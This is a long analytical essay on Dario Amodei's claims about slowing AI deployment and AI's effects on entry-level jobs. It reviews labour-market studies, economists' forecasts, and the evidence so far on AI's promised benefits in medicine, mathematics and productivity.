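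Neither reason concerns jobs. Amodei included "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks, but his proposals dealt mainly with making models safe through outside evaluators and coordination between companies and governments. But he also said that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate.

Amodei also rejected a complete stop. Long's *Anthropic's CEO on slowing AI research*, a Chinese account of Amodei's CBS interview that weekend, reports that he opposed a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill carried prison terms of up to 20 years. Amodei said a ban would mean giving up medical breakthroughs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legal limits on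 its speed.

By then, Anthropic had announced its own slowdown. According to Yang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO: We won't stop AI research unless the whole world pauses*, it postponed the main training run of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. It was also testing a rule that a newly trained model must wait 14 days before helping to develop its successor.

These delays are short compared with the time a technology takes to spread. Six weeks is less than 2 percent of the 6.6 years to the halfway point in the earlier Bass example. In September, Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said he would believe Anthropic was really slowing down if it postponed its stock-market listing or stopped such training for six months, according to Ifeng's *AI's giants want to slow down, but Wall Street and Trump won't agree* (2026). Anthropic went public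 in November, and its announced delay is much shorter than six months.

Even a long pause in development would not stop existing models from changing work. AI still accounts for only a small share of work hours, so firms could expand their use of today's models for years. An AI company can also accept slower development more easily than slower deployment, because it can keep selling the models it already has.

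### What did Amodei say in December?

On December 7, 2026, two short news items reported that Amodei had linked the pace of AI deployment to jobs. The Chinese financial news service Gelonghui attributes the headline claim to him in *Anthropic CEO: AI deployment may need to slow because of employment risks* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reports a weaker claim, that the risks "may constrain" the speed of deployment in the United States. Both paraphrase his remark without quoting it.

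Amodei probably made the remark about jobs in a post on X late on December 6. Gelonghui reports it together with his views on a global pause, including the phrase "but we should try", which International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes from the post. The attribution is not certain, because AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the post, does not mention jobs. The exact wording of the remark is also unclear.

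The two paraphrases mean different things. If Amodei said that deployment may *need* to slow, he was suggesting that someone ought to slow it. If he said that employment risks may constrain deployment, he could have been predicting that worried workers and voters would slow it. EconoTimes also reports that he opposed a unilateral halt to deployment, whereas in the other accounts he was discussing a pause in development.

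If Amodei's December remark was a prediction, it would fit easily with what he said in April. People who fear for their jobs distrust the industry and vote for restrictions or join strikes, which slows the spread of AI. A recommendation would be a larger change, because in April he had treated scarce trust only as a problem for the industry to solve. On this stronger reading, deployment might have to slow even if people trusted AI completely, because the labor market could not adjust in time.

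His position on pausing development seems to have shifted too, or at least his emphasis did. A week after calling a pause undesirable, he wrote that he would support "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", though he thought the chances of getting one were very low. He expected a slowdown at best, in which democracies regulate their own companies and use export controls on chips to hold China back.

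### Pressure to move faster

The federal government has mostly opposed state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing one. Congress has been less willing to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

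Ifeng reported that Trump answered Amodei's September essay by repeating that whoever wins AI wins everything and by describing faster progress as a source of jobs. Sacks objected that companies did not need anyone's permission to refrain from building superintelligence. Sacks is right that a company can slow down without a law, but one that does so alone may lose its customers to rivals, which is why Amodei wants rules that bind all of them.

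Investors also reacted badly to the essay. Shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 13 percent on the first trading day after it appeared. Meanwhile, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek showed no sign of slowing.

Competition with China is a stronger argument against slowing AI development than against limiting deployment. A country that stops improving its models could fall behind in military technology, but China would probably gain little from an Illinois rule about therapists. China also limits what employers can do with AI. In December 2025, Beijing's labor authorities publicized an arbitration case in which a company had unlawfully dismissed a worker after automating the worker's job.

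The more practical threat to limits on AI deployment is that employers can move some work elsewhere. An employer facing strict AI rules in one state can have its documents drafted in another, or buy the finished work from a contractor abroad. Docks, taxi routes and hospital wards can't be moved, which helps explain why unions and legislatures have had the most success there.

AI use at work has kept rising despite these campaigns, though it might have risen faster without them. Researchers could test this by comparing AI use in a regulated occupation before and after a law takes effect, in states with and without the law. They would need to measure how much work people hand over to AI, because a law that requires a human decision can reduce that amount without changing the number of users.

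Entry-level office workers are especially hard to protect in this way. Union contracts mostly cover people who already have jobs, and severance pay goes to people who lose them. A firm can stop recruiting graduates without dismissing anyone, and the graduates it would have hired have no contract to enforce.

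## Does slower adoption save jobs?

Slower adoption gives displaced workers more time to find other work, but by itself it doesn't reduce the number of jobs AI eventually takes. How much the extra time helps depends on whether the economy keeps creating work for people. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose AI displaces ten million workers in total, and up to one million of them can find new jobs each year. If the displacement takes five years, two million people lose their jobs each year and only one million find new ones. Five million are out of work at the end of year five, and the last of them find jobs in year ten. If the same displacement takes twenty years, only half a million people lose their jobs each year, so all of them can find new ones without a backlog.

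| Time AI takes to displace ten million workers | Displaced per year | Peak backlog | Average wait for a new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 million | 8 million | 4 years |
| 5 years | 2 million | 5 million | 2.5 years |
| 8 years | 1.25 million | 2 million | 1 year |
| 20 years | 0.5 million | None | None |

Ten million people have to change jobs in every row of the table. Slower diffusion reduces the peak backlog of people waiting for new jobs and shortens their wait. Once the displacement takes ten years or more, the economy can keep up with it, and slowing it further doesn't reduce the backlog. Distrust reduces the number who have to change jobs only if it keeps some firms from ever using AI.

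The invented total is close to a real estimate by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026). In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report on the next decade, they estimate that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need new jobs. Their range is 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast firms adopt automation and how that affects demand for labor. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, but only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. How quickly these workers find jobs therefore depends on training and licensing as well as the number of vacancies.

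### When slow adoption doesn't protect workers

A firm may stop hiring before it adopts AI, but the calculation assumes that workers lose out only when their own employer adopts it. A law firm that expects AI to review documents within two years has a reason to stop recruiting trainees now, because a trainee takes years to repay the cost of training. The partners only have to believe that a later version will be good enough, even if they don't trust today's AI.

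A firm that adopts AI slowly may also lose customers to a faster one. In the earlier example, a wary firm pays an employee $40 to draft a document, while a rival using AI with a checker pays $30 if the real error rate is 10 percent. The rival can charge less and take the wary firm's clients. The wary firm's drafters keep their jobs until the clients leave, and then may all be laid off at once. Their jobs last longer if the clients also distrust AI and refuse to buy work drafted with it.

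Slower diffusion could also delay the new jobs. Some of the million vacancies a year might come from AI, because cheaper services leave customers with more money to spend on other things and firms need people to install and supervise the tools. If halving the speed of diffusion also halved the number of new jobs each year, the backlog would still peak at five million, but in year ten instead of year five.

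At the opposite extreme, the economy creates no new work for displaced people because AI can do the new jobs too. All ten million would then stay out of work after losing their jobs, whether the displacement takes five years or twenty. Slower displacement would still give them more years of pay, since the average worker would lose their job after ten years instead of two and a half.

Slow adoption also tends to protect people who already have jobs. A firm with twenty years to adjust can shrink without layoffs by not replacing people who retire, but it then has fewer openings for new graduates.

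### Amodei's argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei starts with the usual history of machines and work, using farming as his example. Better plows made farmers more productive. Threshing machines later took over whole parts of the job, but farmers still did the rest and produced more per hour. Even if machines do 90 percent of a job, he writes, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent. Machines eventually did nearly everything and farm employment collapsed, but people moved to factories and later to offices.

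Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course, for four reasons. One is the speed of progress, since in two years AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. He admits that speed alone would make the transition more painful but wouldn't stop the labor market from eventually recovering.

Another reason is that AI affects many fields at once. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so a graduate shut out of one field could once have tried another. AI is now entering all three at the same time, and Amodei expects it to also be good at whatever new jobs appear. He also thinks AI is moving from lower to higher levels of ability, having gone from a mediocre programmer to a very strong one. It could therefore displace less able people across many occupations, and ability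 is harder to change than skills.

Finally, AI companies look for tasks their models can't do and train the next model to do them. A machine that makes widgets may always need someone to load it, and that person's work becomes more valuable as the machine gets faster. Amodei expects AI to keep taking over the tasks left to people.

Speed adds to the backlog by raising the number of people displaced each year, while the other three reasons add to it by reducing the number who find new work. Slow diffusion would solve much of the problem if Amodei were right only about speed, but it mostly postpones the problem if he is right about the other reasons.

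Amodei partly accepts the objection that slow diffusion will soften AI's effect on jobs. His forecast for entry-level jobs ranges from one to five years because some firms will take years to adopt AI, even though he expects AI that can do most jobs in much less than five. "But diffusion effects merely buy us time," he writes. He also doubts that diffusion will be as slow as people predict. He expects start-ups to help slow companies adopt AI, and thinks they may replace those companies if that doesn't work.

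The word "merely" is odd, because Amodei also describes his own remedies as ways to buy time. They include encouraging customers to do more with the same staff, moving employees to other roles and taxing the gains from AI. In his June policy essay, he again wanted governments to buy time by slowing job loss. He evidently values time but thinks it won't be enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees in *On the Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that such measures mostly buy a little time. He argues that protecting jobs would take explicit restrictions on AI, though he doesn't love that idea.

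### Does the January argument fit the April remark?

In January, Amodei wrote that businesses were adopting AI faster than any previous technology, "largely on the pure strength of the technology itself". Three months later, he said that AI can spread only at the speed of trust. If both statements are about firms buying software, they are hard to reconcile, unless the technology's strength is what makes people trust it.

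His point about start-ups is even harder to reconcile with the April remark. If a new company can take a wary company's customers, the wary company's distrust limits only its own use of AI. Distrust among customers or voters could still slow adoption across the economy, so the April remark fits the essay best as a claim about the public's trust.

### The Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law

On May 5, 2026, Amodei appeared with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic event in New York. He used two ideas to describe what AI might do to work (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*).

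Amdahl's law comes from computer science. It gives the most that a whole task can speed up when only part of it gets faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the task that gets faster and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI does 90 percent of a job ten times as fast as a person, the whole job goes about 5.3 times as fast. If AI does that 90 percent instantly, the whole job goes only ten times as fast, because the person who still has to do the other 10 percent limits the pace.

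How many workers employers will want depends on how much more customers buy once the price falls. This is the subject of the Jevons paradox, which the 19th-century British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the use of coal. Suppose AI makes each lawyer ten times as productive and legal services become cheaper. If clients then buy ten times as many services, the number of lawyers stays the same. It doubles if they buy twenty times as many, and falls by 70 percent if they buy only three times as many.

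Amodei's point about filling gaps makes it harder to rely on growing demand to save jobs. If the share of a job that AI can do instantly rises from 90 to 99 percent, Amdahl's limit rises from ten to a hundred, and clients would have to buy a hundred times as much to keep everyone employed. Demand for some things might grow that much over decades, but demand for others, such as tax preparation, is unlikely to.

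Beginners may not benefit even when total employment does not fall. Lichtenberg points out that greater demand for legal services could enrich the partners of a large firm while AI takes over the document review that its first-year lawyers used to do. When AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent is often the part that takes experience.

Lichtenberg presented the remarks as a change of narrative. He suggested that new evidence might have changed Amodei's mind, or that talk of a "bloodbath" might have become too politically damaging for Anthropic. But Amodei had used the same 90 percent example in January, in his account of farming. In May he mostly changed the emphasis, and he kept his caveat about AI's speed.

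By June he was stressing the danger again. In the Bloomberg interview *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), he repeated his forecast for entry-level jobs and described a future with fast growth and high unemployment. In his policy essay that month, he wrote of a "decent possibility" of lasting job loss and warned in a footnote that AI's pace could overwhelm the Jevons paradox.

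### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers a month through June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far AI can do, or is already doing, their tasks, and compares how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

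Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, every 100 of them would have become 110. Instead they became 89, which is 19 percent fewer than 110. Readers can easily mistake this 19 percent, the study's headline result, for the share of jobs that have disappeared.

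Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample, so there is no sign of mass displacement. The gap among young workers comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them rather than letting more go.

Some details suggest that AI is a cause. The gap is largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to assist them. Young workers have also lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces well. Experienced workers have gained in jobs that depend on knowledge from practice.

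Other details are reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how much education each occupation requires. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary for general readers, adds that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up. The three economists don't claim that AI caused the gap.

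Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found something similar but weaker in *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, published in March 2026. They measured exposure to AI partly by what people use Claude for, and followed workers in the U.S. government's monthly household survey. Unemployment had not risen noticeably among the most exposed workers since late 2022. But people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14 percent lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. Older workers showed no such drop.

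Hiring can fall without unemployment rising, because people who don't get an office job may stay in the job they have, take a different kind of work or return to school. Official unemployment figures could therefore leave out much of the harm to graduates.

### Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a Danish study, comes closest to testing whether workers are protected when their employer adopts AI slowly. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, software development and customer support. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, then compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

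Two years after that release, chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. This was true even of daily users. Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some also had new tasks, such as checking AI's output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupations.

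Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that didn't. A firm's caution therefore does not seem to have protected its junior staff.

AI may not have caused the decline, or its effects may reach firms that don't use it, because they stop hiring in anticipation or lose business to firms that do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise both possibilities as problems for any study that compares adopters with non-adopters. Either way, the result gives young workers little reason to feel safe at a firm that distrusts AI.

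However, the Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents were widely used at work. A tool that helps people draft emails may not displace anyone, so slower adoption may have saved few jobs in that period.

### The whole workforce

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, looked for disruption in the workforce as a whole. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) compared how quickly the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and in the early years of office computers and the internet. The mix was changing only slightly faster than it had in the internet's early years, and the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed about the same.

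This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval, but it could easily miss what the payroll records show. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so their numbers could fall by a fifth and barely change the national mix.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a larger gap, found in a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the organization RAISE US. The report found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

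AI probably didn't start this decline. April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had done more than experiment with it. The pre-pandemic trend also exaggerates how many jobs are missing now if low interest rates made white-collar employment grow unusually fast in those years. AI could still have prolonged the decline.

### What else could explain the decline?

Interest rates are the main rival explanation. The US Federal Reserve began raising them sharply in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, which hurts technology companies and other businesses that depend on future growth, and many of these employ large numbers of young graduates. Technology companies had also hired more people during the pandemic than they turned out to need, and the easiest way to correct that is to stop recruiting.

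Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations and found that the gap among young workers remains after excluding technology companies and computer occupations, and after accounting for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates. The gap also kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. By November 2022, exposed jobs had already returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs, so the later fall is more than the end of a hiring boom. Interest rates and over-hiring may explain some of the early decline, but they do not explain well why it continued.

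Education is harder to rule out. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, so anything else that hurts graduates will look like an effect of AI. Graduates do seem to be doing worse than other workers. Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* lists a September 2026 Wall Street Journal story on one of the best job markets in years for Americans without degrees. But AI itself could be hurting graduates, since it is good at the kind of knowledge that degrees certify. Controlling for education might then remove part of AI's real effect.

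Government records don't settle the question. *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), from the Stanford lab behind the payroll study, cites research by Tucker of the Census Bureau, who found that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. After adjustments, though, some of that decline may have begun before the release. The immediate fall is also a reason to doubt that AI caused it, because firms usually need time to learn what a new tool can do.

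Studies covering all workers find little change, while those covering young people in exposed jobs find less hiring. The Danish result is different because the study compares firms by whether they adopted AI, while the American studies compare occupations by whether AI could do the work. All of these results could be correct if AI has so far mainly affected whom firms recruit.

### Economists who expect slower change

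Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, expects modest effects from AI because he thinks firms won't soon find most of its potential uses worthwhile. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimated that AI could help with about 20 percent of the economy's tasks, and that firms would find it profitable to use in about 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks, within ten years. With average cost savings of about 14 percent on those tasks, productivity would rise by only about 0.66 percent over the decade. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast this estimate, less than 0.07 percentage points a year, with Amodei's forecast to show how widely predictions differ.

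Acemoglu's estimate is about productivity, so it doesn't directly contradict a forecast about entry-level jobs. A technology could add little to national output and still replace many junior staff. The estimate also depends heavily on the 23 percent figure, which came from a study of computer vision, where building a system for each task was expensive. A general chatbot costs much less to apply to a new task, although checking its work could still make some uses unprofitable. Acemoglu's ten-year figure now looks low, because workers already use AI in about 6 percent of American work hours, though using AI doesn't necessarily make the work cheaper.

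David Autor, also at MIT, asks which parts of a job AI takes over. He and Neil Thompson argued in *Expertise* (2025) that automation has opposite effects depending on whether it removes the easy or the difficult tasks. Computers took over the routine parts of accounting clerks' work and left the parts requiring judgment, so fewer people could do the job but it paid better. For inventory clerks, automation removed the more skilled parts, so more people could do the job and it paid worse. Counting jobs alone would miss these changes in pay.

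*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, people do new kinds of work that nobody can yet picture, and the main difficulty is moving them into it. In the other, machines do everything more cheaply than people, and human expertise loses its economic value. Slower diffusion would help a great deal in the first future, because workers would have jobs to move to, but in the second it would only delay the loss, as Amodei argues.

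Many economists reject the second future because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. On this view, people would specialize in the work where AI's lead is smallest. Amodei replies in the January essay that if AI is thousands of times more productive, even small transaction costs might make trading with people not worthwhile, and that wages could be very low in any case. Even without transaction costs, comparative advantage guarantees only that trade can be worthwhile, not that wages would be enough to live on.

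In a paper on the AI labor debate for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil attributes the wide range of forecasts to several unknowns, including how fast AI improves, how fast it spreads and how well firms and workers adapt. Amodei and Acemoglu differ on nearly all of these, so evidence about how fast AI spreads won't by itself show who is right.

### How does the 50 percent prediction stand?

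Amodei's prediction has not come true, but its deadline is still years away. In January he said AI was probably not yet displacing jobs, so he never claimed the effect would be immediate. Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI has moved in the direction he predicted, but by much less.

In the payroll data, the gap between exposed and other jobs for workers aged 22 to 25 widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030, five years after the original forecast. To reach 50 percent by then, it would have to widen nearly twice as fast. This comparison favors Amodei's forecast because it counts the entire gap as an effect of AI. But the straight-line projection could be too low if agents start to replace whole jobs instead of single tasks.

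The forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment has less support. Irwin and Brown describe AI's possible effect as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment, and the payroll data show no job losses close to the size needed for even 10 percent unemployment.

Other executives have made milder forecasts. In a January 2026 story in Fortune's *Dario Amodei* archive, chief executives at the World Economic Forum in Davos expected AI to take jobs more slowly than he does. The head of the payments company Klarna agreed with him in February, but expected Klarna's own white-collar workforce to shrink by a third by 2030, not by half. In September, Anthropic published three scenarios for the American job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that up to a fifth of these jobs could go within four years. That figure covers office jobs at every level, so it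 could put more people out of work than losing half of the entry-level ones would.

Amodei's wording makes the prediction hard to judge. He has said that AI "could" eliminate the jobs, and a statement about what could happen is never strictly wrong. In the January essay, he describes AI displacing half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one place and half of them "being disrupted" in another. The prediction may already have come true if a job counts as disrupted when its tasks change, but it is far from true if only jobs that are gone count.

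A fair test would use the stronger meaning and the original deadline of May 2030. The prediction would succeed if, by then, employment of people in their early twenties in office jobs were at least 50 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in other work. The shortfall would also have to be largest where AI works alone, and too large for interest rates or education to explain. A shortfall under 25 percent would be a clear failure, and one between 25 and 50 percent would mean Amodei was right about the direction but wrong about the size. The unemployment forecast would succeed if the official rate had reached 10 percent by the same deadline.

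If the prediction fails, Amodei could use his remark about trust as an excuse, saying that AI was capable of taking the jobs but distrust held it back. Researchers could check this by examining firms that had trusted AI with most of their junior work. If those firms had cut their entry-level jobs by about half while cautious firms had not, the excuse would be reasonable. If they were still recruiting graduates at nearly the old rate, distrust would not explain the failure.

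## Are the promised benefits vaporware, and are the warnings propaganda?

The largest benefits that AI leaders have promised, above all cures for major diseases, have not arrived, but by Amodei's timetable they aren't due until the 2030s. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, which few people outside universities would notice, and made many office tasks quicker, though the time saved barely shows up in national statistics. Critics are right that Amodei's warnings can help Anthropic sell its products, but that doesn't make the warnings false, and some of them have already come true.

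### What Amodei promised

Amodei set out his hopes most fully in his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. They all depend on what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do at a computer. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and his predictions cover the five to ten years after it arrives.

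Amodei guessed that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thinks that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive more than half of all progress in the field, and that researchers make about one of them a year. He argues that skill seems to matter more than money or luck, because the same people often make several. Biologists also tend to make these discoveries long after they become possible. They had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Amodei expects millions of virtual biologists to make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

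He thought progress couldn't be even faster because cells and animals take time to grow, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He expected clinical trials to be less of an obstacle than people assume. Most drugs barely work, so researchers need large, slow trials to detect any effect, but regulators approved the first COVID vaccines, which worked well, in about nine months.

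Amodei's prediction about cancer shows how ambitious this is. He thought deaths and new cases could both fall by 95 percent or more, and noted that death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace, a 95 percent fall would take about 148 years. To achieve it in ten years, death rates would have to fall by 26 percent a year.

He also predicted that AI would prevent Alzheimer's disease, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. His "dream scenario" for poor countries was economic growth of perhaps 20 percent a year. Other AI leaders have been just as hopeful. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CBS in 2025 that AI might help end disease within about a decade.

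Even if powerful AI had arrived on the earliest date Amodei gave, the cures would be due between 2031 and 2036, so it is too soon to call them vaporware. But the deadline is easy to postpone because it depends on when powerful AI arrives, and in February 2026 Amodei agreed that powerful AI had not arrived yet. He also estimates that within two or three years of its arrival, biologists should be making several discoveries as important as CRISPR every year, which can be checked sooner than the cures.

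### Medicine

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is one of the AI-linked drugs closest to reaching pharmacies. In a late-stage trial led by Stein Gold, 36.5 percent of patients taking zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 percent of those taking a rival pill (Stein Gold, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration is reviewing the drug and should decide in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

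This would benefit patients, but it is weak evidence about the kind of AI that Amodei sells. The biotechnology company Nimbus found the molecule with help from Schrödinger, a software company whose programs mainly simulate the physics of how molecules bind to each other. Machine learning helped sort the candidates. Patients were taking the drug in trials before ChatGPT came out.

AI played a larger part in developing rentosertib, a drug for a deadly scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. It tested the drug in a trial of 71 patients and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 milliliters of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost about 20. But each group was small, and the trial's main purpose was to check that the drug was safe.

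Medical advice is the health benefit most people could already have gotten from AI. In Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that Claude had diagnosed problems that "a bunch of fancy doctors" had missed, including for his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Such stories are believable, but people are less likely to tell stories in which the chatbot was wrong. Amodei also said that the models were becoming surprisingly good at drug design. Even if they are, most drugs they design now won't finish trials until the 2030s.

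### Mathematics

AI has done much more in mathematics. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

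Amodei's definition of powerful AI included the ability to prove unsolved theorems, which AI now has. But success in mathematics may not carry over quickly to medicine, because a computer can check a proof on its own, while researchers can test a drug only by giving it to people and waiting for the results.

### Productivity

Experiments usually find that AI speeds up particular tasks. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks such as press releases. Those who could use ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work 18 percent better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents for *Generative AI at Work* (2025). Agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. Beginners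 gained the most, and the most experienced agents gained very little.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result in 2025. It studied 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well and decided at random whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterward believed it had made them 20 percent faster. By early 2026, METR thought newer tools were probably speeding programmers up, but it had trouble measuring the effect because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. The 2025 result is still a reason to be careful with surveys in which people report that AI saves them time.

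Most firms have not noticed a productivity gain from AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, mostly between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of firms used AI, 89 percent of executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years. Some people still cite the 89 percent figure as "over 80%", which is how it appeared in the paper's February version, before Yotzov and colleagues revised it in March.

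Firms that don't use AI could hardly have seen an effect, so the share of AI users that reported one is more informative. If all the firms that reported an effect were AI users, that share was 11 of every 69, or about one in six.

The survey is unusually good because central banks helped recruit the executives in three of the countries, and its organizers took steps to keep out impostors. But these executives used AI for only an hour and a half a week on average. They may also have missed small gains, since the question defined productivity as sales per employee, which rises and falls for many other reasons and doesn't change when an employee finishes a report early and takes a longer break.

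Large gains on single tasks are compatible with tiny gains for whole firms. In May 2026, Americans spent 6.3 percent of their work hours using AI. Suppose they get 15 percent more done in those hours, as the customer-support agents did. Total output per hour then rises by 15 percent of 6.3 percent, or about 0.9 percent. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, which economists would struggle to distinguish from the usual fluctuations.

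The latest American figures fit this picture. Output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The higher figure in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) is an annual rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. The bureau had earlier put average growth in the current business cycle at 2.2 percent a year. That is better than the roughly 1.5 percent of the previous cycle, but the current one began about three years before ChatGPT.

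The economy as a whole grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the same quarter, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Some of that growth came from companies building AI infrastructure. Building a data center adds to national output during construction, whether or not the finished center ever makes anyone more productive.

### The productivity J-curve

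Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that a powerful technology might not raise productivity at first because firms must retrain staff, reorganize work and develop new processes. This takes labor and money, but official statistics mostly don't count the results as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms make these investments and rises too fast once they pay off. A graph of the error over time dips and then climbs, a little like the letter J.

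Here is an example with invented numbers. A firm has 100 employees, and ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI.

| Stage | Employees making products | Employees redesigning work | Products made | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Reorganization | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Afterward | 100 | 0 | 120 | 1.2 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then jumps by a third. The fall is misleading because the ten employees were developing a better way of working, which nobody counted as output. The jump overstates the gain, since the firm is only 20 percent more productive than at the start and invested a year of ten people's work to get there.

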